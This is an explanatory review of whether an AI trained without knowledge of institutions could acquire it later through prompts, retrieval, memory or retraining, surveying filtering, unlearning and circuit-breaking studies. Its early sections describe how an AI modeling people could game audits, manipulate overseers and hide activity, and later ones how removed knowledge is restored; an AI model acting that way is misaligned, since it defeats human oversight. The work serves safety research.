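# How an AI system trained without knowledge of institutions can acquire it afterwards

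## What it means to withhold knowledge of institutions, and how a model comes to know things

A language model acquires most of its knowledge from text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights come to encode many of the facts and concepts in that text. A developer can therefore try to keep a body of knowledge out of the weights, either by removing the relevant text before training or by altering the model afterwards, both of which count as training-time exclusion.

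Most work on excluding knowledge from AI models concerns narrow, dangerous subjects, such as the biology behind biological weapons. Some proposals for safer AI would exclude much more, training a system on science and engineering but leaving out what it would need to act among people. This includes institutional knowledge, which is knowledge of how economies, firms, laws and public bodies work. Such a system might design a bridge without knowing who pays for bridges or who may forbid one. But it could later learn these things. At runtime, the period after training when people use the finished model, it may read documents, search the web, receive corrections and keep notes. Its developer may also train it again later.

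### STEM AI and the case against modeling people

The idea of withholding certain information from an AI system predates current language models. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treated information to keep away from an advanced system as a separate category. The proposal that comes closest to excluding institutions is STEM AI, which Hubinger (2020) described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, then uses transparency tools, which inspect the computations inside a model, to check that it is not reasoning about anything beyond that domain.

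Restricting an AI to STEM is meant to keep it from modeling humans. A system without a detailed model of human behavior should be much less able to trick the people who oversee it. Hubinger did not think the restriction was sufficient, because a model limited to its own domain could still build other models that are not. A STEM AI could still be very valuable, since much valuable work is purely technical, such as protein folding. But it could not help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about humans.

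Hubinger cited Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the reasons to avoid human models. Their main worry is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an advanced AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good, because the AI had no way to aim for their approval. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, its designs will partly fit the inspectors' judgment, and the inspection becomes less useful wherever that judgment differs from what the city needs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which raises the score but makes it a worse measure of what the student knows. In their terms, human modeling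 raises the mutual information between the output and the audit (how much one reveals about the other), so the audit is no longer independent.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that developers may implement even a sound design incorrectly. A faulty system seems likely to do more harm if its behavior depends on detailed knowledge of people, because a good psychological model makes it easier to manipulate people, hide activity from them and find loopholes they overlook. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed simulation of a human might itself have moral status, and that a system that predicts agents might come to contain agent-like parts, though they think this last effect is small. They concede that systems without human models would be harder to put to use, and that even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them.

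### Why institutions in particular

Neither text treats institutions as a separate subject, and knowing about institutions is different from having a model of human minds. A person can know that a factory needs a discharge permit without any insight into the official who issues it. But the two overlap, since an institution consists largely of expectations about what people in certain positions will do. Part of the argument therefore also applies to institutions, whose procedures have loopholes too.

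Institutional knowledge also affects what a system can get done. To carry out a technical plan, somebody has to arrange purchases, hiring, permissions and transport. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computing, lists procuring materials outside regulated laboratories and evading law enforcement as parts of chemical weapons knowledge, alongside synthesis and purification. Those two topics have more to do with suppliers, regulators and police than with chemistry. A system without such knowledge would find it hard to carry out a plan on its own, whether harmful or useful.

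Institutional knowledge ranges from general concepts, such as contract, price or permit, to specific facts, such as which office approves a new well in a given district. There are countless specific facts, and they change. Even a model trained without exclusions lacks most of them and has to look them up. The concepts are far fewer and appear in almost every kind of writing. A system also needs them to know what to look up, since without the idea of a permit it has no reason to search for the office that grants one. Excluding only the specific facts would therefore achieve little, and the proposal's effectiveness depends mainly on excluding the concepts.

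### Where a model's knowledge sits

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to design water pumps, using texts on fluid mechanics, materials science and machining, and removes texts on economies, law and organizations. Given a flow rate and a height, the assistant can size the rotating part and estimate the power the motor needs. It does not know that a town council might own the pump, that a supplier quotes a price and a delivery date, or that a regulator may have to approve any material that touches drinking water.

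The discussion so far concerns the model's weights, which are only one place for knowledge. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, distinguishes knowledge in the weights, working memory in the context window, and external storage. The context is the text a model can read while it produces an answer: the developer's instructions, the user's request, attached files, and whatever its tools have returned. A model can use new information or examples in its context without its weights changing, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

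External documents affect the answer only once they are in the context. In retrieval, software turns the request into a query, finds matching passages in a document collection or on the web, and places them in the context beside the question. Developers can limit the search to a closed corpus (a fixed, vetted collection) or open it to the whole internet.

In the simplest arrangement, retrieval happens once, before the model answers. An agent can retrieve repeatedly because it is a model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a search, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model uses that result to produce its next action. Some developers restrict an agent to an allowlist of permitted tools and websites. Without one, the pump assistant might search for a corrosion-resistant alloy, find a supplier's page that mentions "minimum order"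 and "certified for drinking water", and search for those phrases next. It could then acquire knowledge of institutions that nobody had planned to supply.

The context normally disappears when a session ends, but persistent memory remains. It consists of notes or records that a system writes during one task and reads in later ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that longer context windows do not make such memory unnecessary, because they store nothing between sessions and provide no way to delete records or control access to them.

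Knowledge can also pass from the context into the weights. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a technique in which one model answers with a prompt in its context and a second model learns to give the same answers without the prompt. Anyone trying to maintain an exclusion can read and edit a memory file, the kind of store that *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls token-level. Knowledge in the weights, however, is often less transparent and harder to edit safely, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026).

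The pump assistant could thus learn about institutions in several ways:

- A user attaches a call for tenders, complete with a budget, a deadline and penalty clauses.
- A web search for a part returns pages about the companies that sell it.
- The task description gives something away, as when it asks for a pump that "the district can maintain with its present staff".
- Feedback does the same. A user rejects a design because it costs more than the manager may spend without a vote, or rejects every expensive design and never says why.
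- The developer updates the weights, for instance by training the assistant further on a customer's past projects.

Persistent memory can preserve whatever the model learns in the first four ways. The last is close to ordinary practice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that gains in AI capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks.

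### How developers take knowledge out

Data filtering removes documents or passages on a topic before training starts. The AI company Anthropic used the basic method in its experiments. It scored every document for harmfulness with a classifier, discarded those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter that needs less computing and applied it to biology that could stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. The first stage checks each document for two or more suspect terms from a keyword list. About 92 percent of the main training documents pass. A small language model, which the team trained on documents labeled by experts, then classifies the rest by meaning. For a stricter filter, the team dropped the second stage and discarded every document the keywords flagged, about 8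 percent of documents. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used this method to filter out medicine. For models with 1.8 billion weights, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured by the computing power needed to match a model trained on everything.

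Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge and alters it so that the knowledge no longer shows. The usual method is a short extra round of training with one objective for text to forget and another for text to retain. Circuit breaking, the variant that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, leaves the model's internal activity on harmless text unchanged. On text about the unwanted subject, it pushes that activity into a direction at right angles to the original one, to scramble the information it carries.

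Researchers check either method with closed-book tests, which a model answers from its weights alone, and open-book tests, which supply a passage containing the answer. They may also fine-tune the finished model, training it further on a smaller set of data. If fine-tuning brings back the missing knowledge, they call this relearning.

### What researchers have tested so far

No research group appears to have trained a model without knowledge of institutions and then tested what it could find out about them. The closest experiments on institutional knowledge itself used unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes a side experiment in which researchers tried to remove one school or university subject at a time from Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They scored the results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about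 25 percent.

| Subject to remove | Score on it, before and after | Related subject to keep | Score on that, before and after | All of MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |

Scores in law and economics fell to roughly the level of guessing. Removing law also lowered scores in jurisprudence, whereas mathematics held up when physics was removed. Losing jurisprudence would not matter to someone who wanted to remove all institutional knowledge, and jurisprudence is closer to law than mathematics is to physics. Still, the result suggests that removing one institutional subject damages related ones. Removal is also unreliable. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language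 Model Unlearning* (2024) used a later method on the same model and reported economics scores from 21 to 59 percent, depending on the configuration. All these models had learned law and economics in full before anyone tried to remove those subjects.

Models trained only on science are closer to Hubinger's proposal. Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights from scratch on 191 billion tokens of science and engineering text. They wanted a good small model for education and did not try to exclude institutions. The text covers econometrics, medicine and high-school geography, and a general-purpose model wrote it from passages from the web. They tested the models only on science benchmarks and the 19 subjects in the training text. The model trained on the whole collection averaged 30 percent across those subjects on four-option questions,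 where guessing would score 25 percent, so a low score on law would have been little evidence of exclusion. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) assembled a far larger science collection, 1.7 trillion tokens, but tested it by further training a general model.

The evidence on what a model can acquire after exclusion therefore comes from other bodies of knowledge that researchers have withheld. The main one is biology, which O'Brien and colleagues studied. Another is medicine, the subject of the token-level study and of *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which suppressed medical knowledge during training. These results may not transfer well to institutions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. The rules for licensing a well in one district fit that description, but the idea of a price does not. Recovery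 could also differ. A model without virology can still use the rest of biology to understand a paper about viruses, while a model without the concepts of ownership and contract might have much less to help it understand a lease.

The remaining stand-ins are modern history and computing. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text from before that year. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did the same with English text from before 1931, which also left their model without any knowledge of digital computers. Their collection includes case law, so talkie learned a good deal about old institutions. It also learned about some newer ones. An early version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from the New Deal, his program of economic reform, and the current version has some knowledge of the United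 Nations. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering, which can let in modern text through misdated documents and later editors' introductions, among other ways. Filtering out institutions would be harder than filtering by date, because a warranty clause or the name of a standards body can appear in the middle of any pump manual, whereas a document has a single date that somebody can check.

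## Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Suppose an engineer gives the pump assistant a two-page guide to how the district buys equipment. According to the guide, the water office may spend up to a fixed sum on its own, anything more expensive needs a council vote, and the council meets every two months. The engineer lists the cost of two designs and asks which one could be running before the dry season. Although its training data contained nothing about councils, the assistant can compare each cost with the limit, count the weeks until the next meeting and answer that only the cheaper pump would be ready in time.

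A language model computes each word of its answer from everything in its context, so a rule in the guide can affect the answer much as a rule learned in training would. The model's weights still supply the arithmetic, the grammar and the ability to follow a conditional rule.

### The ununlearning argument

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *UnUnlearning*. They define ununlearning as using in-context learning to give a model knowledge it has lost or never had. They consider only cases where developers want a model to be unable to do something, and leave aside unlearning for privacy, which aims to delete somebody's data.

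They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts and features, and theorems, which are concepts that follow from them. In their example, the axioms include "big", "striped" and "gallops". A cat is an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who wants to stop the model from reasoning about tigers can delete that concept completely, but has to keep "big" and "striped" or the model will lose zebras too. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, using features the model still has.

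A better removal method would not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Unlearning ideally produces a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the unwanted data, and a user could define a tiger for that model too. The claim is that M′(c + x) ≈ M(x) for some added text c, where M is the original model, M′ is the model without the concept, and x is a question about the concept. Data filtering aims at the same ideal, so the argument also applies to it.

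How far the argument applies to institutions depends on which axioms remain. A permit is roughly a rule under which one party may not act until another agrees. Engineering texts contain similar conditions, such as that a valve may not open until the pressure falls below some limit, but it is less clear that a model trained on them would have any notion of a party that can agree or refuse. A developer could try to remove that notion as well, but would face the zebra problem again, because engineering texts constantly mention clients, inspectors and operators, and a model that could not make sense of them would understand those texts poorly.

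Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A developer could instead teach the model that a subject is off limits, but that requires foreseeing the harmful uses, and a refusal can show a user which requests are worth pursuing. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments.

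A commenter on O'Brien's online summary of *Deep Ignorance* argued that a capable model might not need the definition. It could reconstruct a removed concept from a request that describes only the desired effect, helped by scattered traces of the subject in general texts. Preventing this would mean removing the general knowledge too, or weakening the model's reasoning. The commenter thought that the models of the time were poor at such reconstruction but that better reasoners might manage it. The worry is more plausible for institutional concepts than for facts about particular institutions. A good reasoner might work out why two groups that distrust each other would want a written promise with a penalty attached, but it could not work out which office approves wells in a given district.

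### The open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could use knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The stricter filter, which used only keywords, removed 9.36 percent of documents in the second phase, slightly more than in the first. The weaker filter worked the same way in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96 percent. The baseline was a model with the same design and amount of training but no filtering.

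The team first measured the knowledge stored in the model's weights, using the four-option biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. They tested the model once with all the options in the prompt and once with none, comparing in the second case the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

| Model | Biology, options shown (%) | Biology, options hidden (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
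|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Stricter filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Their higher scores with the options shown may partly reflect test-taking tricks, since always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent on the full benchmark. The team had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, but other clues may have remained.

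For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers that defined the subject to be removed and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. They told it to write questions whose single correct answer experts should know without seeing the paper, and which non-experts should find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

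The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper shows these results in a bar chart without printed values, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered model as slightly behind. They suggest that the best answers may draw on both the weights and the context. If so, a passage in the prompt would not fully replace what filtering removed.

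The third condition limits what the result means. Because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, a model could succeed by finding the relevant sentence and matching it to an option, without applying the information to a new problem or combining several sources. The team compares the setting to retrieval that always works perfectly, with no noisy, misleading or conflicting text.

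An equivalent question about institutions would ask which body approves materials for drinking water and include a paragraph that names the body. The result gives good reason to expect a filtered model to answer correctly. It provides little evidence about much harder tasks, such as planning a project around three approvals that are each described in a different document. But these models were small, answered fewer than half of the general-knowledge questions correctly, and had no separate training to follow instructions, so looking up a stated fact evidently requires little ability, and more capable models should do it at least as well.

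O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a model that can find dangerous information with a search tool probably adds little to the risk of misuse, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument does not apply to the case for excluding knowledge of institutions, which is partly about what the system itself might do. The engineer may already know everything in a purchasing guide, but the guide may still enable the assistant to plan around the council.

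### Supplying knowledge and drawing it out

O'Brien and colleagues also tested prompts that covered the subject but didn't contain the answer. They put 16 sample questions with their answers into the prompt before asking other biology questions. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, especially when the answer options were hidden. The examples were a poor substitute for a passage that stated the fact.

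*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the study that removed medicine, found something similar. When asked medical questions without any reference text, its filtered models used medical words but almost always incorrectly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models evidently did not pick up medical concepts from the vocabulary in the questions.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also cites an apparent counterexample. In 2019, Radford and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on English documents and found that prompts could bring out some basic French. GPT-2 could have learned this French in training, because the English documents occasionally contained short runs of French, such as quoted sentences. The case is therefore better evidence of incomplete filtering than of learning from a prompt.

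It still matters for institutions, because a filter could easily leave similar fragments behind, such as the warranty clauses in pump manuals. A prompt could then draw out partial knowledge that a closed-book test had missed. A system that succeeds on an open-book test might also combine these fragments with the supplied text, and the score alone would not show how much each contributed.

### How circuit breaking blocks a supplied passage

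Filtering changes what a model has learned to recall, but the model can still process new text about the subject. Circuit breaking targets this processing by scrambling the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues added small sets of weights at six of the model's 32 layers, the successive stages of its computation, and trained only these additions.

The model processes a passage in the prompt through the same layers as any other text. If the passage concerns the unwanted subject, the added weights disrupt the computation that would carry its information to the answer. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models were less able to answer questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The same was true of models trained with a variant that disturbed their internal activity during training to bring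 out the unwanted knowledge, and trained them against it.

The two defenses complement each other because filtering holds up far better under further training, while circuit breaking can stop the model from using a passage supplied in the prompt. No combination the team tested withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together.

Circuit breaking would be harder to use on institutions than on biology. It requires one collection of text to disrupt and another to preserve, and the biology study could take both from sorted scientific papers. In a pump manual, a delivery term or a certification requirement may share a paragraph with the operating pressure. Training that reliably disrupted the model's processing of the delivery term might also damage its reading of the pressure. A pump assistant that became incoherent whenever a document mentioned a price couldn't learn about institutions from a purchasing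 guide, but it would also be useless for many ordinary engineering documents.

Refusal training is another option, and removing a subject from the training data does not necessarily make refusal harder to teach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The questions came without supporting passages, so the result does not show that a model would still refuse when a user attached a medical text.

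### When developers want the model to use what it is given

Some developers want a model to still be able to use unlearned information when it appears in the prompt. A company may have to remove a customer's records or a copyrighted chapter from a model's weights, but the customer may later paste those records into a prompt and expect help with them. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models keep this ability after unlearning.

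One study tested models that had been fine-tuned on a benchmark of invented author biographies, which could not have appeared in any model's original training data. It applied six unlearning methods to 5 percent of the material, then tested the models on the removed authors with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. All six methods impaired the use of supplied facts to some degree. On Gemma-2B-IT, a model with two billion weights, performance with the fact supplied fell by 15.5 to 100 percent. Some outputs were fluent but wrong, such as one that placed an author's childhood in Tokyo when the prompt said Karachi. Others were strings of repeated syllables.

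Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to the way most unlearning works. Training penalizes the model for producing the unwanted content, and the penalty spreads to cases where the content appears as evidence in the prompt. Their remedy adds a third term to the usual objectives of forgetting some text and retaining other text. For a question q with the removed fact c in the prompt, it penalizes

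KL( p_new(answer | q, c) ‖ p_original(answer | q, c) ),

averaged over the removed facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The new model thus learns to answer as the original did whenever the fact is present, while the forgetting term still discourages it from recalling the fact unaided.

The team applied the remedy to three of the six methods (NPO, RMU and UNDIAL) on Gemma and the larger Qwen3-8B. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Each pair of scores below compares ordinary unlearning with the version that has the extra term.

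| Model and method | Fact not supplied | Fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

In the RMU results, the model fails almost every question from memory, with or without the extra term. But one version can use nearly every supplied fact, while the other can use almost none. A developer who ran only closed-book tests would miss this difference.

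The remedy also worked in one example where the prompt listed an author's given name, middle name and surname separately and the model had to assemble them. Scores fell when Peng and colleagues put the fact in longer, noisier text or added conflicting statements, but stayed well above those of ordinary unlearning. The questions were all about things such as birthplaces and literary themes. The models had lost facts about particular authors but kept every concept they needed to understand those facts. A model that lacked the basic concepts of institutions would not have all the concepts it needed to understand facts about institutions.

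A developer who controls the context can benefit from a model's ability to use supplied knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping hazardous biology out of the weights and giving the model access to a database of it only when a trusted user needs it. The developer of the pump assistant could likewise attach the drinking-water standard for one job and withhold everything else about the regulator. But if users can attach their own files, any of them can supply the withheld information.

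## Whether a model can use documents whose basic concepts it lacks

An attached file supplies knowledge only if the model can make sense of it. The models in the experiments so far had most of the concepts they needed. Without the concepts of ownership and contract, the pump assistant might repeat a purchasing rule word for word and still be unable to use it in planning.

A model without a document's basic concepts would lack what research on companies calls absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked why some firms profit more than others from knowledge produced elsewhere. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. A company without chemists, for example, gets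 little out of a chemistry journal. What a firm learns now also makes related things easier to learn later.

Absorptive capacity describes firms and depends partly on how their staff communicate, so the comparison with a language model is imperfect. It still suggests three ways the pump assistant could fail. The assistant might dismiss the purchasing rule as irrelevant, misread it, or understand it but not see how it affects the project. Absorptive capacity is also cumulative, which is less reassuring for anyone who wants to keep knowledge of institutions out of a model, because the first few concepts the model learned would make the next document easier to understand.

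### Learning an invented legal system

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to measure how well models learn from a document that contains new knowledge. Specialists wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented some of the material, including new financial instruments and a fictional country's legal system with its precedents. They altered real sources or used recent and obscure ones for the rest. The average input is about 10,400 tokens long, and half the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

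To check whether the documents were necessary, the team removed them from 1,000 tasks and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best of its ten models, on those tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 percent of them, compared with 23.7 percent of the full benchmark when it had the documents. The ten models averaged 17.2 percent on the full benchmark with the documents.

| Type of task | Examples | GPT-5.1 (%) | Lowest of the ten models (%) |
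|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Legal advice, finance, management | 25.3 | 13.5 |
| Rule systems | Regulations, games, programming languages | 23.7 | 13.8 |
| Procedures | Product manuals, workflows | 23.8 | 13.9 |
| Discovery from data | Experimental records, simulations | 18.1 | 8.0 |

These scores understate how good the answers were, because an answer must pass every yes-or-no check for its task, and tasks have 16.6 checks on average. If the checks were independent, a model that passed each one 90 percent of the time would solve only about 17 percent of tasks with 17 checks. The checks are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can get most of each answer right and still score close to the average.

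In one task, an operator wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that was not in the documentation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But its alternative plan omitted the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which was in the documentation, and did not specify the drone or the destination. The model passed only two of the task's four checks, so it failed the task. This resembles the failure that matters for the pump assistant, because the model left out a permission requirement that it had been given.

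The benchmark has two kinds of legal task. In the regulatory tasks, the rules resemble a reference manual, and the model has to find the right provision and apply it. All ten models solved more than 29 percent of these, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent. In the legal advice tasks, the model has to work out who the parties are, weigh evidence and reason from principles. Models scored much lower on these, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower. Management tasks were easier than legal advice, and GPT-5.1 gained 5.9 points on them when it reasoned at greater length. The pump assistant is therefore likely to handle a fixed spending limit better than a dispute over who must pay for a late delivery.

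Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, and many had more than one. Depending on the model being tested, it ignored something in the document in 55 to 66 percent of failures and misapplied something in 60 to 66 percent. Stronger models tended to ignore less but misapplied about as much. Between a third and almost half of the failures included a formatting mistake, which has little to do with understanding the subject. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 percent of tasks when the context was shorter than 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10 percent when it exceeded 32,000, so a two-page purchasing guide is a much easier source than a full procurement code.

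Newer models have replaced all ten, so these scores no longer describe the best AI systems. Newer models within the group did not always score higher either, since GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1.

The more lasting limitation is that every model in the test already knew what laws, courts, parties, penalties and money were, although the fictional country's statutes were new to it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they write that the knowledge in the benchmark is new while the model brings its own reasoning. They did not measure human performance, partly because non-experts might lack the background to engage with the documents, which is Cohen and Levinthal's point applied to human readers.

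### Training a model to learn from documents

Part of the skill of using unfamiliar documents doesn't depend on the subject, and developers can train it. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 705 long documents with invented, altered or obscure content and 4,179 questions about them. To train a smaller model, they had a stronger one write out its reasoning for each question, first extracting the relevant rules from the document and then applying them. They didn't give the stronger model the correct answer, but when it failed, they showed it one of the criteria it had missed and had it try again. For each question, they kept the correct line of reasoning that best suited the smaller model.

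| Training | Qwen3.5-4B on CL-bench (%) | Llama3.2-3B on CL-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.06 | 3.04 |
| Answers only | 9.32 | 4.25 |
| Answers with reasoning written by a model that knew them | 8.59 | 2.71 |
| Context-CoT | 12.85 | 7.57 |

The smaller models learned more from examples of how to get from a document to an answer than from the answers themselves. Their scores remained low, and the training material covered the same four types of task as the test, so it is unclear how far the skill transfers between subjects. If it transfers well, a developer who trains the pump assistant to use unfamiliar datasheets will also make it better at using purchasing rules. The developer would at least have to keep invented laws and markets out of the training documents.

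Larger models are also better at picking up a rule from examples. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Accuracy on a general test of learning from examples in the prompt rose from 44.85 to 72.25 percent.

The same team then gave models worked examples of a false rule from science, mathematics, computing or history and asked a question whose correct answer followed the real rule. The prompts contained hints about the false rule, for instance that it was somebody's personal theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still followed the false rule in 40 percent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82 percent. Li and colleagues treat this as a fault to correct. The result also suggests that existing knowledge often does little to stop a model adopting a rule that comes with consistent examples. A model without any knowledge of institutions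 would have even less basis for rejecting such a rule, and might accept a forged purchasing guide as readily as a real one.

### A model from before computers

Historical models come closer to the case of missing concepts. Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie, their pre-1931 model with 13 billion weights, could write programs in Python, a modern programming language. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. They ran the same test on historical models of different sizes, each paired with a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

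The historical models solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, but improved slowly and steadily as the computing power used in training increased. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the line from the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

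Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. If so, it used a concept it already had, since people wrote about ciphers and inverse operations long before 1931. It lacked the notation and any concept of the machine that would run the program. It made up for both by imitation, but only on problems where the answer was a very short step from the example.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of lacking the concept of a computer, because the modern models were also trained on a lot of code and their advantage may come from practice with Python. A better control would be a model trained on text about computers but not on any programs. The historical models were also trained on worse text, most of it automatically transcribed from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance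 of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Even so, talkie did about as well as its modern counterpart on language understanding and numeracy.

A long explanation might have helped more than a few functions, but talkie has little room for one. According to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the model's context holds 2,048 tokens, about a fifth of the average input in CL-bench. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. Later that year, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) included the original talkie in its list of historical models, but not the successor.

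### How much later history leaks in

A test like this means little if the model already has the knowledge it is supposed to lack. The historical model talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues describe historical models as free of contamination by construction. Newer transcription software is another possible source of contamination, because it reads old pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

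Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking several historical models about events after their cutoff dates. The chat version of talkie gave correct information about 0.9 percent of 1,025 later events, and almost never gave the right year as well. But it gave both correct information and the right year for only 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff, most of which its training text had probably covered. A model can evidently fail the test on events its training text covered, so a low score is weak evidence that the text contained no leaks.

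The leaks that researchers have traced came from misdated documents and later notes in old texts. Luo and colleagues found that their model, with a 1913 cutoff, had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from long-running publications whose records gave the year the series began. Liu trained a classical Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840 and initially dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After a thorough rebuild, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its editor from 1924. Tests of the finished model did not reveal the remaining modern material, which Liu found only by searching the text.

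Leaks hardly affect how to interpret talkie's programs, because changing one sign in a supplied line requires no modern knowledge. They would matter more for questions about institutions, where a good answer about a purchasing rule might depend partly on leaked concepts.

Liu's models also give a small example of how a model handles a word for something it has never encountered. The prompt began a definition of "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese term for a train. The model trained on the badly dated books continued that this was what people now call a train. The cleaned model explained that the name came from the force of fire. It had derived something true from the parts of the word, but it did not mention rails or passengers. Liu chose this example from fourteen prompts as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

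### Which parts of a book help

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment with Kalamang, an Indonesian language that has fewer than 200 speakers and that models had almost never seen. The models received several hundred pages of reference materials on the language. Their best scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models are now old, but the materials clearly helped them.

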